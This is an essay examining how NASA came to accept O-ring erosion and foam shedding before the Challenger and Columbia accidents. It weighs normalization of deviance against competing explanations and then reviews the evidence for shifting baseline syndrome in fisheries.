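On STS-112 in October 2002, foam from the bipod ramp hit one of the boosters and left a gouge about four inches wide and three deep. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. The program's managers, chaired by Ron Dittemore, decided against it. They told the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5, even though the next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. They later moved the deadline to after STS-107.

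Because the foam loss was labeled an action instead of an anomaly, it didn't have to be resolved before the next launch. Program rules also didn't require managers to discuss an open action at the readiness review for STS-107, and the documents from that review don't mention the foam.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on October 31, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented the case for flying. According to the slides, foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, the design had not changed, and the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The claim about the design was wrong, because NASA had changed the ramp. The claim about probability may well have been true, but it only compared the next tank with earlier ones, so the reviewers could not tell from it whether the earlier tanks had been good enough.

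NASA's headquarters safety office added an estimate of a 99 percent chance that no foam would be lost from the same area. Its staff had counted only the 61 flights since the last bipod loss they knew of, which left out three earlier losses. They had also included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam, and counted flights without pictures as flights without a loss. The Board's figure for a loss, about 10 percent, is roughly ten times what the estimate implied.

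Bryan O'Connor, NASA's top safety official, questioned the tank project's reasoning. After discussion, the reviewers changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", which at least acknowledged a danger. They signed the certificate for launch, and NASA did not change the tank for either of the next two flights.

### The strike on *Columbia*

The day after *Columbia*'s launch, the photo reviewers saw the foam hit the wing. They had never seen such a large piece strike an orbiter so late in the ascent. The contractor that ran most shuttle operations correctly classed the strike as out-of-family under NASA's definition.

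That classification soon had little effect. By January 20, the debris had been logged in the engineering support room as about the size of the piece from STS-112, although that piece had hit a booster rather than a wing. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked for NASA's rationale for continuing to fly after STS-112. She read the slides and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review and had not challenged the rationale there. Ham was also helping to manage the next launch, and the Board concluded that her questions were mostly about whether that flight could go ahead on time.

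Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. They had checked it against projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. For the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, they used a similar formula based on ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not break through because foam is lighter than ice. They told managers that the uncertainties were large.

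Staff also made three requests for outside help in photographing the wing, and the Defense Department had started preparing when Ham stopped the effort. She had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, but never asked the team analyzing the strike. That team then heard that it would have to show a "mandatory" need. This meant proving that the damage was dangerous, which it could not do without the pictures. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand for proof the night before *Challenger* flew.

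Emails from January 22 show that not everyone had come to see foam as harmless. Ham asked whether foam was too light to cause any safety-of-flight damage. "NO", replied Lambert Austin, who ran the office that looked at how parts of the shuttle affected one another. He reminded her of the original no-debris requirement and wrote that no review since then had been able to rule out a catastrophe. Ralph Roe, another senior manager, asked whether they could "bound it some how by size". So the managers still knew the original standard and the reason for it. But Roe's question suggests that they had not agreed how large a piece of foam was too large, and so had no threshold for judging this strike.

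At the management meeting on January 24, Ham heard a short spoken summary of the analysis and asked if the damage would be "a turnaround issue only". The answer was "Right." The official minutes do not include the discussion.

NASA had reacted differently in 1988, when debris from a booster hit *Atlantis*. Mission Control had the crew inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm, and the commander later said it looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. *Atlantis* landed with 707 dents and a missing tile, and may have escaped a burn-through only because a thick aluminum plate sat behind the gap. *Columbia* had no robotic arm on STS-107, but a spacewalk could have revealed the damage. NASA later calculated that if managers had known about the damage before the seventh day of the flight, *Atlantis* might have reached the crew in time.

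### What became of the reforms

NASA had changed a great deal after *Challenger*. Vaughan lists new systems for recording anomalies and trends, astronauts in management, and readiness reviews in which engineers could take part at every level. NASA also "re-baselined" its failure analysis. Staff reworked their account of how parts could fail and what would result, reviewed every problem on the critical items list, and fixed what they could.

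NASA required staff to analyze hazards when they designed a system and again when they changed it, but had no process for updating the analysis when something went wrong in flight. After STS-112, nobody revised the hazard report that had accepted foam damage in 1992, and it was still in use at the STS-113 review.

The Challenger Commission had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA set up a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the field centers still got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". The GAO suggested central funding, but NASA had still not introduced it when *Columbia* was lost.

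Budget cuts then undid some of the improvements. Funding rose after *Challenger* but fell again in the 1990s, and NASA cut safety staff and gave more of their work to contractors. Under a contract that took effect in 1996, it dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. NASA's outside safety panel reviewed the change that year and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that the program was using past success to justify greater risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same communication problems in 2003.

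The schedule had tightened as well. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on February 19, 2004, and thought it could lose political support if it was late. To meet the date, it needed ten flights in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. A long delay to STS-113 would have threatened the date and kept the station's crew in orbit beyond an agreed limit of 180 days. The Board thought schedule pressure had probably influenced the decision about STS-112, but it relied on the timing and on what employees said about the general pressure, and produced no document in which a manager gave the schedule as the reason.

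Vaughan argues that NASA carried out much of what the Commission had recommended, but that the recommendations were incomplete. They mainly addressed managers' decisions and NASA's procedures. The Commission asked nothing of the White House and Congress, which set the agency's budget and approved its goals, so the pressures returned. This explanation fits the sequence of cuts and warnings better than the idea that NASA simply forgot, although Vaughan accepts that nobody can tell how much forgetting contributed. She also warns that hindsight draws attention to the reforms that failed, while any accidents the reforms prevented go unrecorded.

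### How alike were the two cases?

Vaughan was a researcher and writer for the Board, and she lists chapter 8 of its report, which compares the two accidents, among her publications. The chapter describes the histories of foam and O-rings as "identical trajectories" and applies her account of how danger signals lose their force, so the Board's agreement with her isn't independent support for her theory. But Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, also remarked on "echoes" of *Challenger*, and the flight records can be read without relying on Vaughan's theory. Before the report came out, many people at NASA saw no parallel.

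One of the chapter's parallels seems too strong. It says NASA demoted both problems to a lower level of risk before each accident, and cites the O-ring joint's return from category 1 to 1R. But the Challenger Commission described documents that still used the old category, not a decision to lower it.

Vaughan notes two differences between the cases. NASA expected to repair tiles before the shuttle had ever flown, whereas nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. Engineers had also written worried memos about the O-rings for years, while investigators found no similar series of memos about foam. The first difference may explain the second, since few engineers would write an alarmed memo about damage already covered in the maintenance budget.

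The two cases also differed in how closely managers followed rules. Vaughan's study of *Challenger* stressed that people had closely followed procedure. During *Columbia*'s flight, the management team met five times in sixteen days although the rules required daily meetings, and an informal chain of command made some of the decisions. Vaughan accepts that this departure from the rules is the one part of the Board's statement of organizational causes that doesn't apply to *Challenger*.

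The physical records also differ. O-ring damage became more common after 1984, and NASA accepted more of it. Foam shedding stayed roughly constant over the life of the shuttle, apart from jumps such as the one on STS-87, and one of the larger bipod pieces came off as early as 1983. The chapter's description of engineers absorbing "worsening anomalies" therefore fits the O-rings better. For foam, the clearest change was in what NASA had to do after a loss. In 1983 it had to close the problem, at least on paper, before the next launch. In 2002 it gave itself two more launches, the second of them *Columbia*'s, to find an answer.

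## Does normalization of deviance explain the accidents or only redescribe them?

People at NASA could point to 24 safe shuttle landings before *Challenger*'s last launch and 87 more between the two accidents. If that experience showed that damaged O-rings and falling foam were tolerable, the engineers and managers were simply learning, and "normalization of deviance" is an unkind name for it. So it matters how much evidence a safe flight provides.

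### What a run of safe flights can prove

Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of disaster and that no flight affects the next. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^24 equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* for which 24 safe flights would not be surprising, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 percent. For 87 flights, it is about 3.4 percent. These are upper limits rather than best guesses, but they mean that NASA could not have ruled out a one-in-ten chance of disaster per flight from 24 safe flights alone.

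| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 87 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 99.9% |

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Twenty-four safe flights could hardly show which estimate was right, since such a run was likely under either. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights in a row to support the managers' figure from its flight record alone.

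The record of other rockets was a better guide to the shuttle's risk. Feynman cites a range safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of earlier rockets, about 1 in 25, and who thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

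Counting flights only as safe or lost also leaves out information, because a shuttle can return safely with damage that warns of a later failure. NASA's managers found the eroded O-rings reassuring because the erosion had reached only about a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, which they called a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load that should not have cracked it at all, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. He also found that the data behind Thiokol's formula for predicting erosion scattered by a factor of two in each direction, so erosion twice as deep as predicted should not have been surprising.

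Another weakness of the 11.7 percent bound is that it assumes the risk stays the same. One booster manager made that assumption in 1987, after the accident, saying that NASA had been taking "essentially the same risk" ever since it first saw erosion (quoted in Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*). But the joints were at 53°F or warmer on the 24 earlier flights, and at 31°F on *Challenger*'s last. Even a long record of flights in mild weather is very little help in estimating the risk of a launch in freezing weather.

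In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to work out what NASA could have known. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, on the 23 earlier launches with usable data, including those without damage. They found strong evidence that O-ring damage was more likely in the cold. Combining this with a model of how damage leads to failure, they estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with 2 percent at 60°F.

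The 13 percent estimate warrants caution because the statisticians had to extend their curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, and they knew by then which variable to look at. Their method was ordinary, though, and in 1988 a committee of the National Academies used the same O-rings as a worked example when it advised NASA on how to rank the shuttle's critical parts.

If the 13 percent risk is accurate, the launch would probably have succeeded. NASA would then have had 25 safe flights, one of them in freezing weather, and the next engineer to worry about the cold would have had a harder time convincing others.

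This shows that people at NASA drew conclusions their record couldn't support, but not that Vaughan is right about why. The engineers and managers at the teleconference compared temperatures only among flights with damage. Anyone can make that mistake without a shifting standard or a culture of production, and the University of Waterloo reprints part of the statisticians' introduction to teach students about it. If poor statistics were enough to cause the accident, "normalization of deviance" would just be a name for the sequence of events. It explains the accidents only if it accounts for why people accepted these dangers but stopped flights for others, and why better-informed colleagues didn't correct them.

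### Near misses in the laboratory

Vaughan's process depends on people treating a safe return as reassurance even when luck contributed to it, which psychologists can test. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they first asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed differently from both.

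In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about an earlier near miss chose the riskier one more often, because the situation felt less dangerous to them. This can be reasonable if the near miss is evidence about the risk, as when a truck crosses a bridge that someone doubted could carry it. A near miss provides no such evidence when the outcome is known to depend on chance, as with the roll of a die. Dillon and Tinsley examined whether participants had learned from the near miss in this way, and concluded that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, they had become more willing to take the risk without learning that it was smaller, which is close to what Vaughan says happened at NASA.

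Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they see it as a disaster that almost did. Similarly, in an experiment about an approaching hurricane, people who heard that an earlier storm had spared everyone were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing, or who heard about a narrow escape in which something had visibly gone wrong.

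That second finding makes NASA's behavior look stranger. The failed nozzle joint on flight 51-B was a highly visible narrow escape, and on the laboratory evidence it should have alarmed people. Mulloy did respond with a launch constraint, but then kept waiving it. Something more than an individual's tendency to overlook a lucky escape kept the flights going after that, and Vaughan's organizational explanation could help explain it.

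The experiments seem solid, though most come from the same small group of researchers. The nearest independent check concerns a related effect, outcome bias, in which people judge the same decision more favorably when it turns out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a classic experiment on medical decisions with 692 participants instead of the original 20 and found the bias again. Their result supports Dillon and Tinsley's first finding, about how people rate managers, but doesn't test the second, about what people then choose to do.

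Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural science students in Ireland, found that the 106 students who reported a close call in the past year tended to see farm work as more dangerous. A survey can't establish which came first, because students who do riskier jobs may have both more close calls and good reason to worry. It also counts only events that students recognized as close calls, so it misses people who had one and treated it as routine, the group that matters most for Vaughan's theory.

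Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 paper in which Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues counted the anomalies that NASA staff reported on shuttle missions. The counts fell as flights accumulated before each accident, and the four researchers thought staff had got used to the problems rather than solved them. A falling count is ambiguous, because engineers also fix problems. But according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Peter Madsen, one of the four, found that staff recorded near misses better when leaders stressed safety and the project's importance, and that reporting was low when *Columbia* launched. If reporting depends on what leaders stress, a low count can't be taken as a sign of a safe vehicle or as proof that staff had normalized its problems.

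### Hindsight and the dangers that never became accidents

An investigator who starts from a wrecked shuttle already knows which memo mattered, and can easily look back through years of warnings and conclude that the people who ignored them missed the obvious. Vaughan anticipated the objection that hindsight distorts such explanations. She reconstructed what engineers knew before each flight, in the order they learned it, so her account is less critical of them than the Commission's. It shows that the signals were mixed and weak, and why a competent person might have signed off on a launch.

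Vaughan's method does less to address the choice of case. Researchers study normalization of deviance in cases that ended in disaster. They rarely study the accepted departures that never hurt anyone, and the shuttle had many of those. The Columbia board counted more than 3,000 waivers for the shuttle's most critical items, but only two problems destroyed a vehicle. If NASA accepted thousands of dangers by much the same procedure, acceptance alone cannot explain why the O-rings and the foam were the ones that killed people. The physics of the joint and the wing explains that. Vaughan can explain why nobody stopped the flights first, which is a narrower claim than many of her readers take away.

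Vaughan compares two of NASA's decisions. NASA grounded the shuttle over a cracked fuel duct but kept flying with eroded O-rings, and she attributes the difference to how clear the signal of danger was. This is an explanation because the evidence could have contradicted it. But she supports it with only one well-chosen example. A much stronger test would take a few dozen problems from the same records, chosen without regard to what happened later, and have someone rate the clarity of each signal before looking up whether NASA had halted flights.

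*Columbia* provides another kind of check, because Vaughan published her theory seven years before that accident and couldn't have tailored it to the foam. But the investigators who applied it there also started from a known accident and reasoned backwards.

### Culture or power?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents in highly complex systems are probably unavoidable, objected in the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had explained the accident by culture instead of power. On his reading, the engineers at Thiokol said the launch was unsafe and their bosses overruled them to please a customer, so the engineers did not share a mistaken belief that it was safe.

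Vaughan replies, in part, that she never left power out, because the culture of production starts with political pressure from above. People who have absorbed that culture's assumptions don't need orders to act on them. This is reasonable, but it makes the two positions hard to tell apart, since any pressure can be redescribed as culture once people stop noticing it.

Perrow's explanation, power, and Vaughan's, culture, predict different things about what the engineers believed. If Perrow is right, they should have gone on thinking the joint was unsafe and been overruled each time, whereas Vaughan's account implies that they mostly agreed to fly. The record from 1981 to 1984 supports Vaughan, since Thiokol's engineers calculated the erosion limit themselves and nobody had to force them to use it. The evidence is less clear by the middle of 1985, when Boisjoly was warning Thiokol's management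 in writing that the joint could kill people. Perrow has the better case for the night before the launch. The engineer who was told to take off his engineering hat had not come to see the danger as normal, and neither had Boisjoly and Thompson. Vaughan can explain why their argument was unpersuasive by NASA's usual standards of proof, but the managers decided whose standards applied.

So the two explanations may cover different periods of the same history. Years of agreed decisions made the O-rings an ordinary problem. When a few engineers later objected to one launch, a few managers had the authority to go ahead anyway.

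### Rules kept and rules overridden

Some of the people involved never accepted that NASA had followed its own rules. McDonald, for example, objected about the 40°F limit. But Vaughan found that even the waivers had followed procedure.

Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by following a rule. Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times with every signature in order, but the constraint didn't stop any of those launches. Vaughan's evidence is a strong answer to the charge of misconduct, but it doesn't answer the charge that the procedure had become useless, and she wouldn't claim that it does.

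Whether managers knowingly broke rules affects how an agency should respond to an accident. If they did, the agency can punish them and expect the next managers to behave better, but if they were following rules that had become ineffective, replacing them won't help because new managers will follow the same rules.

The people involved also benefit from different explanations. Engineers who objected look best if the accident is blamed on overridden warnings. The booster manager quoted earlier said that erosion had become "accepted and indeed expected", so that it was no longer an anomaly. This is a clear description of normalization, but the manager had good reason to prefer an explanation that blamed a process rather than a person.

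### Fine-tuning

In *Challenger*, published eight years before Vaughan's book, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) gave a different account of the same accident. They argued that repeated success changes what decision makers believe about the odds of future success. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, then keep adjusting the system as they try to learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning. Each adjustment lowers the probability of success a little, and the process "continues until a serious failure occurs".

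Much of this overlaps with Vaughan's account, including the way people gradually get used to things. But in fine-tuning, people use up a machine's margin of safety by changing the machine or how they run it. Raising the leak-check pressure, which probably caused more erosion, is a good example. In normalization, people change their minds about what the machine's behavior means, even if the machine stays the same. They did this when they accepted a calculated limit of 0.090 inch, since nobody had changed the joint.

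Fine-tuning implies that the physical record should get worse over time. The O-ring record did, but the foam record mostly didn't. Starbuck and Milliken's account therefore fits part of *Challenger* well but fits *Columbia* poorly, and Vaughan's theory fits *Columbia* better. Starbuck and Milliken also treat engineers and managers as having separate responsibilities and goals, whereas Vaughan stresses how much the two groups had in common. The thousandfold gap between the risk estimates Feynman collected is some evidence against her view, but those estimates were for the whole vehicle, and an engineer could believe the overall risk was 1 in 100 while thinking the O-rings were fine.

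The phrase "until a serious failure occurs" is also a problem, because an organization that hasn't had an accident can always be said to be on its way to one. Other researchers treat an accident as part of a cycle rather than the end of a process. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes work by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, who found that organizations go through cycles of learning and forgetting. Sedlar and colleagues report a similar "cycle of failure" from Larry Heimann. A new organization fears doing something dangerous, so it is cautious and has few accidents. It then turns its attention to the cost of precautions it may not need, and trims them until something breaks. NASA's safety budget followed this pattern closely, rising after *Challenger* and falling in the 1990s. The cycle explains when caution fades, but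 it is less useful for explaining how a particular damaged part came to seem acceptable to the people examining it.

### What the wider literature shows

Since 1996, writers have found normalization of deviance in hospitals, refineries, railways and fire stations. If the idea explains something general about organizations, there should be evidence of it in this literature. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and selected 33 papers on high-risk industries. They sorted what the papers discussed into seven components, including production pressure, leadership, culture and a lack of negative consequences, and combined these into a model in which people depart from procedure, nothing bad happens, the risk comes to feel normal, and they depart from procedure again.

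The model fairly summarizes the literature, but it is weak evidence that the process happens this way. Sedlar and colleagues themselves call it "preliminary and untested". Of the 33 papers they reviewed, 21 relied on secondary data and another seven were case studies. One person did the coding. The reviewers used no quality-assessment tool, reasoning that most of the papers were conceptual, and treated a paper's presence in the databases as enough evidence of its quality. They also excluded 20 papers because they couldn't get the full text, a large number compared with the 33 they kept. They left out another four that dealt only with the shuttle, so the best-documented case is missing from the sample.

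The same components appear across industries, which might reflect a common process, or equally that the writers had all read Vaughan and went looking for what she found. The review also suggests that the idea itself is somewhat loose, because the model makes the normalization of risk a central step but only 16 of the 33 papers refer to it. Eight of the nine papers on process industries such as oil and chemicals do so, compared with three of the fourteen on healthcare and five of the ten others.

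A few of the papers report new observations. In one set of 28 interviews, experienced pilots described getting used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced colleagues, though they may also have been better at it. Researchers who rode with and interviewed Australian train drivers found that the drivers had come to read signals in a way that kept trains moving faster. On some journeys they drove under caution signals the whole way, which made the cautions what Vaughan calls routine signals.

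What troubles me most readers of this literature tend to miss, because the vocabulary hides it.

Sedlar and colleagues define normalization of deviance as growing used to risk by repeatedly departing from standard procedure without harm. Their examples include clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors early to speed up work in the operating room, and firefighters who skip safety checks. These people break a written rule that stays in place, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied mostly followed NASA's procedures and used them to change the standard. An auditor with a rulebook could therefore catch the clinicians, but at Marshall would have found O-ring damage within the approved limit.

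### A workplace that kept its standard

Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which has a much better record. For *Dead Reckoning* (2021), she observed controllers at four facilities in New England and described how they notice small deviations and correct them before they grow. Controllers have a clear standard: under radar, they generally keep aircraft at least three nautical miles apart near airports and five elsewhere, unless the aircraft are separated by height. If two planes come closer than the rules allow, it counts as an error even when both land safely. A safe outcome therefore doesn't loosen the standard, as it did at NASA with the O-rings.

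The contrast suggests that not every organization under pressure normalizes deviance, since controllers are under plenty of pressure too. But it can't show which difference between the two groups matters. Controllers handle similar situations many times a day and learn within minutes whether they judged one correctly, while shuttle engineers had a handful of flights a year and worked on a machine that nobody fully understood.

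Air traffic control also allows exceptions to its fixed separation distances. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found more than 15,000 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport had been less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Many such encounters can be legal, because the fixed distances don't apply when a controller lets pilots keep clear of each other by sight.

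### Diagnosis before the outcome

The best test of Vaughan's theory would be a diagnosis made before anyone knew the outcome. The 1999 shuttle review team made one when it warned about relying on past success, less than four years before *Columbia* broke up. This is some evidence for the theory, but nobody has counted the similar warnings, at NASA or elsewhere, that were not followed by an accident.

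Waiting for an accident is a poor way to judge such a warning. Suppose a critic puts the risk of losing a flight at 1 in 10 and the agency puts it at 1 in 100. A loss would favor the critic's estimate by ten to one, but a safe return would favor the agency's by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one. It would take about 24 safe flights in a row to favor the agency's estimate by ten to one, and people might dismiss the critic as an alarmist long before then.

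A better forecast would be about the next decision instead of the outcome of the next flight. Someone who thought NASA was normalizing O-ring damage in early 1985 could have written down that, if damage to a ring exceeded the predicted maximum, the reviewers would find a reason to keep flying rather than halt flights to fix the joint. The response to the 51-B ring would have confirmed this within months, without an accident. The forecaster could also have predicted that NASA would halt flights for any problem that posed a clear and immediate threat, such as the cracked fuel duct. Repeated wrong predictions of either kind would have counted against the theory.

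## What is shifting baseline syndrome, and how good is the evidence for it?

Shifting baseline syndrome, as Daniel Pauly meant it, is a loss people may not notice because they never saw what came before. For example, a young fisher who has never seen a grouper as long as a person may not suspect that anything is missing. NASA's managers, by contrast, still knew the original no-debris rule when they accepted foam loss.

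Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how older and younger people, or more and less experienced ones, saw the state of their surroundings. The studies contained 77 measures, of which 64 showed a clear difference in one direction or the other. In 55 of those 64 (86 percent), the older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or reported more change in it.

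An age gap this consistent is hard to dismiss. But researchers have done much less to test Pauly's further claim that people who don't know what has been lost will also misjudge what to restore.

### Pauly's page

Pauly's one-page paper *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) is about fisheries scientists rather than fishers. He argued that scientists use the size and mix of fish stocks at the start of their careers as their baseline and measure change from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk again, and the lower level becomes the new baseline.

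Suppose a fish stock of 100,000 tonnes shrinks by 30 percent during each of three scientists' successive careers. Each scientist sees a loss that is bad but not catastrophic. By the end, only 34,300 tonnes are left, a loss of about two-thirds, and none of the three saw the whole decline. If the third scientist proposes restoring the stock to its size at the start of his or her career, the target will be 49,000 tonnes, less than half the original amount. Pauly was concerned that people use the wrong reference point both when they estimate the losses from overfishing and when they choose a target for recovery.

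Pauly's remedy was to take old records seriously, including those that scientists tend to dismiss as anecdotes. A colleague's grandfather, who fished the Kattegat between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, used to be annoyed when bluefin tuna, which nobody would buy, got tangled in his mackerel nets. A scientist who started from modern catch figures would have had little reason to think that tuna belonged there. Pauly pointed out that astronomers test their hypotheses against ancient sightings of comets, sunspots and supernovae, and that oceanographers have methods for using scattered old readings of sea temperature. Fisheries scientists had no comparable methods for using anecdotes like the grandfather's.

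Pauly's page contains no survey and tests nothing. It relies on an analogy with other sciences and a few good anecdotes, which is a reasonable way to propose a hypothesis. Researchers adopted the idea enthusiastically. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, counted 1,560 citations and also found a forerunner. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, who ran fisheries investigations in Australia, examined fishers' answers when asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or declining. Their answers changed steadily with age. Dannevig took this as evidence about the fish stock, but researchers since Pauly have mostly attributed such patterns to the fishers' perceptions.

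### Two kinds of amnesia

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways of losing a baseline that Pauly's term can cover. In generational amnesia, newcomers never knew the earlier state. In personal amnesia, individuals forget or update their own memory of it. A retired fisher who caught groupers every week in 1970 but now insists that they were always scarce has personal amnesia. A grandchild who has never seen a grouper has generational amnesia, although the grandchild has not forgotten anything.

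Papworth and colleagues also set conditions for showing that either has happened. The environment must have changed, and people's perceptions must fit the record of that change. If fish stocks have fallen, older or more experienced fishers should describe a richer past than younger ones do. If they do so where the records show no decline, misremembering is the more likely explanation. To show personal amnesia, a researcher has to find people who lived through a documented change but believe that things were always as they are now.

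These conditions are sensible but hard to meet, because researchers turn to people's memories mainly where nobody kept good records to check them against. The 2009 paper included a survey about birds in an English village. One of its researchers warned in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) that time can distort individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

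### The best day's fishing

In 2005, marine researchers published what they described as the first quantitative test of shifting baseline syndrome. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over sixty years. Old fishers listed five times as many species that had gone from plentiful to scarce as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing grounds. On their best days, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

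Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the islands off West Africa. Fishers aged 50 or over recalled a median best catch of 200 kilograms, compared with 75 kilograms for the middle-aged group and 52 for those under 30.

Asking fishers about their best day's catch gives older fishers an advantage because they have fished on more days. Even if the sea never changed, someone with forty years' experience would probably have a better record than someone with ten. How much better depends on how catches vary. Suppose both go out 200 days a year and their catches follow an exponential distribution, with many small hauls and a few large ones. The expected best of *n* days is then roughly the average day's catch multiplied by (ln *n* + 0.58). This is 8.2 times the average after ten years and 9.6 times after forty, a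 difference of only 17 percent. If very large hauls are more common, so that the chance of exceeding a given weight falls with the square of the weight, the more experienced fisher's best catch would typically be twice as large.

Neither assumption produces a difference anywhere near 25-fold, so this objection doesn't undermine the Mexican result. The gap in Cabo Verde is a little under fourfold, and luck could account for a fair part of it, as could fishers exaggerating their catches when they retell the stories.

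A fisher's best catch is also an indirect measure of their baseline. A young fisher may never have had a large catch and still know from older relatives that the sea once held many more fish. The Mexican researchers' question about which species had been abundant is a more direct measure of what Pauly meant.

### A fish that nobody under forty knew

Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010), in *Rapidly shifting baselines in Yangtze fishing communities*, interviewed fishers along the middle and lower Yangtze. They asked whether the fishers had heard of the baiji, a river dolphin that a search in 2006 had failed to find, and the Yangtze paddlefish, which could grow to seven meters. This is a simpler question, and faulty memory is less likely to distort the answers. There were 599 participants, aged 22 to 90, according to Mongabay's *Extinct animals are quickly forgotten* (2010), and the interviewers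 prompted them with photographs, local names and descriptions.

More than 70 percent of participants under 40, and of those who had started fishing after 1995, had never heard of the paddlefish. It had been a valuable food fish until its population collapsed in the 1980s. Samuel Turvey described listening to old men explain the best way to catch one on a long-line, then turning to a man of 30 or 40 a couple of meters away who had no idea what they were talking about. By contrast, about 90 percent of all participants recognized the baiji, perhaps because conservationists had campaigned for it and ignored the paddlefish.

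This is the most convincing of the fishing studies. Exaggeration by old people cannot explain its findings, because nobody doubts that paddlefish existed. The loss of knowledge also tracked the animals' decline from the 1970s onwards, as Papworth's conditions require.

But Turvey and colleagues also found that fishers of every age were strongly aware that the Yangtze was being depleted and damaged. A fisher could know this without knowing what a paddlefish was. Although the fishers had lost part of the baseline, they were not content with what was left, and more than 90 percent did not want their children to become fishers.

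### Fifty years of trophy photographs

Photographs don't rely on memory. In Key West, Florida, passengers on day-trip fishing boats used to hang the day's largest fish on a board at the dock and pose beside them. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 of these fish in photographs from 1956 to 2007, using the height of the board for scale and standard tables to convert length to weight.

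The average trophy shrank from 19.9 kilograms to 2.3, mostly because the species changed. In the late 1950s, large groupers made up two-thirds of the weight on the boards. By 2007, nearly three-quarters of the trophies were snappers, which were little more than a foot long. Regulators had banned boats from keeping two of the biggest grouper species, which explains part of the decline, but the decline remained significant when McClenachan left the protected species out.

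Passengers in 2007 still paid as much for a day's fishing, which cost between $40 and $48 in inflation-adjusted terms throughout. The number of passengers per trip did not change significantly between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan took these figures as a sign that anglers' baseline had shifted.

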